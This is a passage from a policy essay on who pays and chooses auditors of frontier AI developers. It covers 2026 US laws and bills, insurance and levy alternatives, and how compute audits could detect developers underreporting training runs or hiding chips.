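| Who licenses the auditor | Nobody | Nobody | Commerce Department | State office, from 2029 |
| Must audit firms rotate? | No | No | No | No |
| Does anyone repeat the audit? | Not required | Not required | Under Secretary may order it | Not required |

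The officials who write the New York and IVO rules could probably limit how long an AI developer can keep the same auditor, as California does with its six-year limit for emissions verifiers. Such a limit would be hard to apply while only a few firms are qualified to do the audits.

### Certificates that help in court

Under a Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years. According to LawAI, an IVO's certificate would help a company in court but not fully shield it from liability. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have gone further by giving developers a shield from injury lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

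LawAI expects developers to select and pay the certifier under these schemes too. Legal protection makes the certificate worth much more than the audit fee, so developers would have a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier. Carbon credits create the same problem. If a court gave a certificate only limited weight, as in Connecticut, developers would have less reason to seek leniency, and the court could still look at what the certifier had missed.

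### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

In June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress to require independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Quartz, 2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

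The draft has the same payment rule as the FRONTIER Act but not its license requirement. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. This happened in Gujarat, where prices fell below the cost of doing the measurements even though auditors needed a certificate.

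Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to critics by saying the company would make it clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A state could then exclude unqualified evaluators, but developers would still choose among the rest. Mowshowitz thinks this choice matters a great deal because the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab.

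OpenAI has endorsed the similar AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only the Illinois law requires audits, so the endorsement is weak evidence of who OpenAI thinks should hire the auditor.

### The case for licensed competition

Fathom, a non-profit that drafted model legislation for IVOs and backed SB 813, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that government can't keep up with AI and companies can't be trusted to grade themselves. It wants government to set the safety outcomes and license competing bodies to verify them. Companies would opt in to gain public trust and legal clarity. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, so it has no obvious stake in the audit fees.

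LawAI, which criticises the idea, traces it to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets". By LawAI's account, supporters of the idea argue that private verifiers work closer to the technology than any agency does, that competition should push them to improve their methods, and that rules fixed in advance would go out of date. The FRONTIER Act follows this reasoning by letting each IVO propose its own methods and explain how it will keep them current.

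The bill's sponsors emphasise uniform rules and a focus on the biggest firms. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. It would also require very large developers to retain an IVO, whereas Fathom's version would let a developer that dislikes scrutiny opt out.

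Competition improves audits only if clients want better ones. Some may, because a developer that sells to banks or governments could gain from a respected auditor's approval. But a developer whose main product might be suspended because of a six-monthly report has a strong reason to prefer an IVO with undemanding methods. New York's garages passed more cars when drivers had other garages nearby. The license sets a minimum standard, since officials must find every part of an IVO's plan adequate. Competition for clients would tend to pull IVOs towards that minimum.

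### An auditor with very few clients

The small number of AI developers makes the conflict worse. In the earlier formula, leniency pays when q × n × f > s × L. Suppose the only penalty is losing the license, and an auditor has k clients that are equally profitable and would stay equally long. Then L equals k × n × f, and the formula reduces to:

leniency pays when s < q ÷ k

The size of the fee cancels out. With q at 0.5, the emissions verifier with 40 clients is better off honest if the chance of detection is above 1.25%. For an AI auditor, that chance must be above 25% with two clients and above 50% with one. The FRONTIER Act would require only a handful of companies to hire an IVO, so most IVOs would probably have very few clients, and keeping them honest would require a chance of detection near the top of this range.

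Two things could make the real numbers less alarming. A large accounting firm that became an IVO would risk its reputation with thousands of other clients. And if only two or three IVOs had licenses, a developer couldn't easily replace a strict one, so q might be much lower than 0.5. Licensing more IVOs to create the competition that Fathom wants would raise q.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

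LawAI proposes replacing IVOs with mandatory liability insurance. Insurers would assess developers' risks to price them, and an insurer that misjudged a risk would pay for the mistake.

Suppose a developer must buy $1 billion of insurance, and the true chance of a claim for the full amount is 1% a year. A fair premium, ignoring costs and profit, is $10 million. An IVO that wrongly put the risk at 0.5% would lose nothing unless someone caught the error. An insurer that made the same mistake would charge $5 million and expect to lose $5 million a year. The insurer therefore has a reason to estimate the risk accurately even if no regulator checks its work.

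This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because the developer still chooses the insurer and will favour the cheapest, which may be the one that most underestimates the risk. That insurer probably wouldn't discover its mistake for a long time. If the chance of a claim is 1% a year, it has a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Managers who win business by charging too little could collect bonuses for a decade before a loss occurs, so their interests may differ from those of the insurer's owners.

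An insurer also can't lose more than the cover it has sold or the capital it holds. If it has sold $1 billion of cover and the developer causes $100 billion of harm, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $99 billion. Liability insurance covers only harm that a court would make the developer pay for.

The premium may also be too small to change a developer's behaviour. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so a $10 million premium is about 0.3% of that. If better safeguards halved the premium, the developer would save $5 million, which is unlikely to persuade it to delay an important release. Much larger cover would give it a stronger reason to do so, but someone would have to be able to pay the claims.

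Another essay on LawAI's site points out that an insurer with many clients benefits when one client's precautions protect the others. A homeowner who fireproofs a house isn't rewarded for also protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street gains from every fire that doesn't spread. One insurer covering every frontier developer could likewise profit from paying for safety research that no single developer would fund. This argument is strongest when insurers compete least, and a single insurer would leave developers with no other insurer to turn to.

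Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses an arrangement in which developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. They might then set up a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have done, and watch each other to limit their own losses. Each member would want strict inspections of its rivals but might resist them in its own labs, and competitors would be reluctant to open their labs to one another.

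### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

Insurers price house fire cover using records of thousands of past fires. For AI catastrophes they have almost nothing to work from, and waiting won't help much. If five developers each had a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year, there would still be about a 61% chance that none of them had one in ten years. If each had a 0.1% chance per year, that figure would be about 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help an insurer tell apart two risks that differ tenfold, and the models would have changed completely in the meantime. Several developers with the same flaw might also all make claims at once, and the insurer could not offset one loss with premiums from the others.

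An insurer without a record of losses has to inspect its customers. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never produced a way to verify customers' security. Inspecting a few AI developers should be easier than inspecting thousands of businesses that use AI, but the cyber market suggests insurers won't necessarily do it.

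Insurers can also decline the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked the government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If insurance were compulsory and no insurer sold it, developers would have to stop work or lawmakers would have to waive the requirement.

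Catastrophe bonds avoid the risk that an insurer can't pay. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors hand over the money in advance and a separate company holds it as collateral. The developer pays them a regular return, and they lose their money if a defined catastrophe happens. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a license. The market price would also give the public a rough estimate of the risk. However, investors have no better data than insurers, so they would probably rely on an expert assessment. If the developer paid for that assessment, investors would face the same conflict of interest as in ordinary bond ratings, where Standard & Poor's became more generous after it began charging issuers.

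Trout (2024) proposes a government program for AI disasters instead. Developers above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power they used, adjusted for efficiency. They couldn't shop around for a lower fee, because there would be only one program. But if the fee depended only on computing power, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one that used the same amount, so someone would still have to inspect developers to reward good safeguards.

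Insurance would probably help most if the insurer hired the auditor. Auditors of factory working conditions reported more violations when the brand paid than when the factory did. An insurer with a billion dollars at stake has a similar reason to want to learn about problems early, although it would worry mainly about losses it had to cover.

### Paying through a common fund

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in July 2026, to be overseen by the federal government. Independent technical experts would review AI models for the body. Claims Journal (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and SpaceX's Elon Musk praised the plan. Some industry leaders therefore seem willing to accept reviewers that no single developer hires.

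Joint funding of a review body by AI developers protects its reviewers better if developers cannot stop paying. If five developers each gave a fifth of the budget voluntarily, any one of them could threaten to withdraw its share after a harsh review. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Developers as a group might still prefer lenient standards, so the people who run the body would also have to be independent of them.

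Lawmakers already have most of what they need for a levy. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its law, and the FRONTIER Act would collect fees to run its register of developers. Congress could add the cost of audits to those fees and let the Under Secretary assign a licensed IVO to each developer. The Under Secretary would have far fewer assignments to make than a regulator assigning emissions verifiers, and would already hold the IVOs' disclosures about their funding and ties. At first, too few IVOs might qualify for a random draw to mean much, but even if an official chose between only two, the developer could not dismiss the one that gave it a bad report.

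## Whether auditors of AI compute would face the same incentives

Under the US laws and bills of 2026, auditors would mostly judge how AI developers manage risk. They could also check compute, meaning the chips and processing operations a developer uses to train and run its models. Compute ought to be easier to check than the emissions a forest project prevented, since an inspector can count chips but not the trees the project saved.

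*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes audits of AI compute as a first step towards slowing AI development. Companies would regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers. An outside auditor would check that each company uses the compute visible to the auditor as reported, and that it has no hidden compute.

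### What the auditor would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. The scheme is meant for agreements between states, but most of it would fit a national law too. It covers only large uses of compute, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months.

- A developer declares that it trained a model with certain data, code and operations. The auditor checks that it did.
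- The rules require something of the model, such as a test of whether it can help build weapons. The auditor checks the result.
- A data center declares its large users and what they ran. The auditor checks that it left nothing large out.
- A firm or state declares its large clusters of chips. The auditor checks that it has no others.

A developer that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If auditors would catch cheating 90% of the time on three checks and 10% of the time on a fourth, then the chance of detection, s in the incentive formula, is about 10%, even though the average across the four checks is 70%.

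The operations in a training run come from a product much like the one for a coal plant's emissions:

operations = chips × seconds × top speed of a chip × share of top speed achieved

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 5 million seconds (58 days). Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that, so the run takes 10²⁶ operations. An inspector can count the chips, and the manufacturer publishes their top speed, but the running time and the 40% come from the developer's logs.

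An auditor can also estimate the total number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. As a rule of thumb, the first stage of training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of a word) it processes. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33.3 trillion tokens therefore also needs about 10²⁶ operations. The auditor can compare the two results, as an inspector can compare a coal plant's fuel with the electricity it sold. The rule works less well for later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

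| What the firm declares | How someone else could check it | What rests on logs or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned and their location | Find a random sample of serial numbers | Very little |
| Data-center capacity | Power meters, satellite images | How hard the chips worked |
| Operations in a training run | Rerun parts of it on trusted chips | Running time, speed achieved, which runs count |
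| Purpose of each job | Read a sample of the code and data | Whether the job counts as AI research |
| No chips left out | Sellers' records, site inspections, whistleblowers | Whether those records are complete |

The purpose of a job is the hardest thing for an auditor to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log every job's chip-hours, user and chip type, and then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, though they admit that this line is hard to draw. In their example, research that makes AI more capable takes 64% of a company's compute, customers take 19%, and 7% is idle.

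Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundaries of capabilities research are too fuzzy for a perfect definition, so they would rather count a harmless job as capabilities research than miss a real one. This is a sensible rule for an audit because it settles doubtful cases against the client. An auditor would have to misapply the rule to be lenient, whereas a verifier of a forest project can be lenient by accepting an optimistic forecast.

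A developer could also hide work by reporting it under the wrong category. If a company with 500,000 chips reported 7% of them as idle, those 35,000 chips could do about 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year at the speed in the earlier example. A power meter would probably reveal that they were running, because busy chips draw much more electricity than idle ones. Research reported as customer service would be harder to detect. Power readings may help to distinguish training from everyday use, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to determine what a job was for. The auditor would need the logs, and under Dean and Larsen's scheme those contain no transcripts for customers who have asked the company not to keep their data.

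Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. They reached this figure by argument, so a trial at a real company might give a different one.

### One number decides who is regulated

In the EU ETS, hiding a tonne of emissions saves an operator one allowance, whether it emits 20,000 tonnes or 2 million. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so underreporting would help a developer only if it brought the reported figure down to that threshold or below. A developer at 1.02 × 10²⁶ would escape the law by reporting 3% less, while one at 5 × 10²⁶ would gain nothing by reporting 4 × 10²⁶.

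An EU verifier may treat an error below 5% as immaterial at most plants. A compute auditor couldn't use the same standard for models near the compute threshold. It would have to be most precise about these models, whose developers have the most to gain from a slightly lower figure.

The developer in the example could stay below the threshold honestly by stopping training after 33 trillion tokens and declaring 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of declarations just under 10²⁶ would therefore not prove that anyone had lied. In Gujarat, only independent measurements showed that the readings just below the pollution limit were false.

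The rules on what to count leave more room for argument. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the total includes the original training run and any later "substantial modification". If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then updates it three times, using 4 × 10²⁴ each time, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. If the auditor agrees that one of the updates was not substantial, the total falls to 9.8 × 10²⁵ and the model is no longer covered. Officials would have 180 days to write criteria for these cases. Clear criteria would probably improve accuracy here more than any change in who pays the auditor.

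The temptation to stay below the threshold is greatest for a developer that has never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. Once it has trained one, the law applies to it however much compute its later models use. Keeping those models below 10²⁶ would still save the developer some work, because it must publish a report on each new model above the threshold.

### What outsiders can estimate

It is hard to tell from outside which models are above the threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. AI labs usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, according to a Chinese news report on the disclosure, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*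 (IT之家, 2026).

The outside estimates were too high, an error that can make a firm look regulated when it isn't. This helps a dishonest developer, because if outsiders have often guessed too high, the developer can dismiss a correct estimate as another mistake.

Suppose outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three either way, and a developer that used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations declares 0.9 × 10²⁶. Even an outsider whose estimate happened to be exactly right couldn't say that the declaration was false, because 0.9 × 10²⁶ is well within the range of error. Estimates this rough can't serve as back-checks near the threshold. Someone has to see the logs, and if only the paid auditor sees them, nobody else can contradict the auditor.

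Financial records can show that a company uses an enormous amount of compute, but not whether any one run crossed the line. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The 58-day run in the earlier example takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an invented price of $2 an hour, it would cost $139 million, or about 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

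A lower threshold would cover more of the capable models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the company's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks its training is more efficient. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold by rule, which is the wrong direction if capable models keep needing less compute. But some developer will be just above any threshold lawmakers choose.

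### An auditor with four clients

Under the previous section's formula, an auditor with few clients has more to lose from annoying one of them. A specialist auditor's fixed costs make this worse. Suppose a compute auditor has four clients that each pay $10 million a year. It spends $24 million a year on experts and secure equipment, however many clients it has, and another $2 million on each client. Its annual profit is $8 million, and losing one client would reduce that to zero.

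| Per year | Four clients | Three clients |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $40 million | $30 million |
| Fixed costs | $24 million | $24 million |
| Costs of serving clients | $8 million | $6 million |
| Profit | $8 million | $0 |

One client brings in a quarter of the auditor's fees, and losing it would eliminate the auditor's annual profit of $8 million. If an adverse report has a 50% chance of losing the client for five years, the expected cost of honesty is 0.5 × 5 × $8 million, or $20 million. If the regulator catches the auditor being lenient and expels it, the auditor closes and loses five years of profit, or $40 million. Leniency is therefore more profitable only if the chance of being caught and expelled is below 50%.

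Without the fixed costs, the break-even chance for four clients would be 12.5%. The auditor with high fixed costs might do better than the example suggests if it could move its experts to other work after losing a client. But a firm that can't easily do so is almost as dependent on its largest client as an in-house department would be.

An auditor of AI compute could realistically have four clients. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and concerns model safety, so these firms may never hire compute auditors. If they did, the six would be a very small market.

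Suppose two auditors share the market, one with four developers as clients and the other with two. If the regulator suspended the larger auditor, the smaller one would have to triple its work or leave four developers without an audit. Dean and Larsen suggest that each developer make a disclosure every two weeks. If the four developers had no auditor, a 12-week suspension, about as long as the CDM's suspensions of DNV and SGS, would hold up 24 disclosures. The regulator would probably let the larger auditor keep working, as the CDM's Board did.

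A fine wouldn't interrupt the audits, but if the chance of detection is 10%, it would have to exceed $200 million to outweigh the $20 million expected cost of honesty. That is 25 years of the auditor's profit, so the auditor would go bankrupt before paying it. Protecting the auditor from dismissal works better. If the client's chance of dismissing it were only 5%, the expected cost of honesty would fall to $2 million and the break-even chance of detection to 5%.

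### Dependence on access

An assessor can also depend on a developer for access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which kinds of evidence were missing.

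Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is plausible. But outsiders can't check METR's judgement against evidence they can't see, and METR would presumably need the company's cooperation to do another study. A developer that can refuse to let an assessor back in has much the same power over the assessor as a client that can refuse to renew a contract.

Auditors also need AI to investigate AI. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. Nothing suggests that this changed METR's findings. But if a fund paid only auditors' fees, auditors would still depend on developers for their tools.

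The law can guarantee auditors access. The FRONTIER Act would entitle the licensed bodies that assess the largest developers to see unredacted material at any time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a voluntary version, in which evaluators from several organizations would work inside the company with about as much access as its own risk teams. They would monitor figures such as the company's compute allocation. Using several evaluators raises the chance that one notices what another let pass, provided each can publish its own view, but Anthropic would still decide whom to invite.

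### Chips leave a trail

Compute is much easier to audit than offsets because an inspector can check hardware cheaply and more than once. Suppose a developer has declared 500,000 chips but secretly moved 5,000 of them to another site. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. The 5,000 hidden chips would need about 19 months to do 10²⁶ operations, so a yearly inspection would probably come before they finished.

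This test fails if the developer left the 5,000 chips off its list. The inspector would then need a list from someone else. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using identity marks that are hard to fake. Sellers already know who first bought each shipment. Chips already in use are harder to trace because some will have changed hands without a record. There are also many chips to track. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million of a single model, the H100, in 2024.

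A lower threshold makes hidden chips harder to find. At 10²⁵ operations, a developer needs only 500 of them to finish the same job in 19 months, and the inspector must check about 3,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one.

If a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the company's bills show how many chips the developer used and for how long. An auditor can compare those bills with the developer's logs, much as an emissions verifier compares a coal plant's records with its supplier's invoices. However, the bills don't show what the developer ran on the chips.

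The companies that keep these records may not be neutral. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) notes that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it computing power. A supplier that profits from a developer's growth has some reason to help it avoid regulation. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, is one of the six companies that promised the White House they would hire an auditor. Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centers, so no outside data center operator has billing records for them, although the factory that made the chips should have a record.

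Still, a false declaration would need several companies to keep matching false records. Similarly, a coal merchant could forge an invoice for a power station, but it would risk prosecution to benefit another company.

Developers have a further reason to keep honest totals of their compute. A company selling shares wants investors to know how much compute it has, but may want a regulator to think it has less. Dean and Larsen would like compute reports to become part of financial disclosures, where false statements carry liability. This would deter false totals more than false figures for single training runs, which investors have less reason to examine.

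### Audits that data centers already buy

Data center operators already pay for audits. Many cloud companies hire an accounting firm to test how they protect customers' data and describe the results in a SOC 2 report. Others pay a certification body to confirm that they meet ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. In both cases the audited company normally chooses and pays the auditor.

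These audits show that outsiders can work in a data center and examine its records under confidentiality rules. They provide much less evidence about whether a paid auditor would report compute honestly. They check security controls, such as who can enter the building or log in. Customers want those controls to work, but they have no such interest in whether a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

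Financial audits come closer, because they cover what a company spends on compute. When Anthropic applied to sell shares in October 2026, it published largely audited accounts. But Strauss and O'Reilly point out that it had not yet filed its contracts for computing power with cloud companies and doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them.

Export controls produce government records as well. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and a seller that applies for a license has to name the buyer. Baker and colleagues think that reliable checks on how buyers use the chips could replace some of these bans. A foreign data center would then have a strong reason to want a favourable audit, since its supply of chips would depend on the result. If the data center also chose the auditor, the conflict of interest would be much like the one over offset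 credits.

### When a state accredits its own firms' auditors

Under a treaty that limits compute, the government itself may want reported compute to be low. A national regulator has some reason to expose a developer's false declaration, but a government that has promised other countries to stay below a limit would reveal its own breach by doing so. If that government also accredits the auditors, it decides whether to punish lenient ones.

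If inspectors discover half of all lenient audits but the government acts on only a tenth of those, s in the formula is 5%. More inspections would help little, because s would reach only 10% even if inspectors discovered every lenient audit.

Audits of AI compute could run into problems already seen in emissions schemes. The Board of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) favoured its members' own countries, and Germany did not get full access to most of the Chinese projects it tried to inspect.

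Compute treaties are still proposals, so there is no record of how auditors behave under one. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical tools aren't ready either. It suggests that until they are, a pause in training would probably require states to switch off their data centers and check on them with inspectors and satellites.

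Nuclear arms control offers two models of inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. A rival state has no wish to please the firm it inspects, but it may be biased against the firm or use the inspection to spy. Teams with members from both sides would limit both dangers, though they might disagree about the cases that matter most. A milder option is to have foreign experts evaluate each national accreditation body, as the EU does for emissions. That works among countries that broadly trust each other's courts and regulators, but it might not work between the United States and China.

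Baker and colleagues suggest a way to give governments a stake in honest reports. A government should usually learn of a violation on its own territory before foreigners do. If it stays silent and other countries find the violation, they can treat the silence as a sign that the government was involved. The penalties Baker and colleagues list include sanctions and export controls, which also hurt the country that imposes them. States may therefore hesitate to use them, as the CDM's Board hesitated to penalize its largest verifiers.

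The limits in a treaty need some margin, because a state could split its computing to stay under them. If inspectors ignore anything below 10²⁶ operations, it could do 9 × 10²⁵ on hidden chips and another 9 × 10²⁵ in unreported work at a declared data center, for a total of 1.8 × 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half of the overall limit.

Anthropic's figures make auditing compute look harder. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls them really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. A commenter points out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the most capable ones may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Both may be right, since the largest models could remain easy to detect while a few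 thousand chips become enough to train models with last year's dangerous capabilities.

### Which remedies carry over

| Remedy from emissions schemes | Use in compute audits |
|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | Carries over, even with only two or three auditors |
| A common fund pays a fixed fee | Carries over, but must also cover tools and come with a right of access |
| Unannounced back-checks | Strong for chips, fair for operations, weak for the purpose of a job |
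| Extra pay for accuracy | Works where a back-check gives a clear answer |
| Bans on consulting and ownership ties | Carry over, but leave fewer qualified auditors |
| Rotation of audit firms | Hard until there are more firms |
| Suspension | Hard for the same reason |
| Fines and liability | Limited by what a small auditor can pay |

Assigning auditors and checking their work complement each other here, as they did in Gujarat. A developer can't replace an assigned auditor, which matters most when an auditor earns all its profit from one client. An assigned auditor could still skip the tedious work of matching logs to chips, but an inspector with a list of 300 serial numbers could discover this in a day or two.

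Rotating auditors could expose an AI developer's secrets, a risk that doesn't arise at a cement kiln. Each new audit firm learns where the developer keeps its chips and perhaps how it trains its models, and some of the firm's staff may later work for a rival. Back-checks of training runs carry the same risk, because the second auditor needs access to the same secrets as the first. Developers will object to both practices on these grounds, and the objection will often be valid.

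Baker and colleagues propose that the auditor rerun parts of a training run on a separate cluster that both sides have secured. The cluster would release little more than a verdict on whether the declaration is accurate, so a second check would reveal almost nothing new about the model. The system still needs much research, including ways to detect data and code that a developer has designed to fool the test. Until it works, a regulator could have its own cleared staff repeat a random share of the audits, starting with the chip counts and cloud bills, which contain the fewest secrets.
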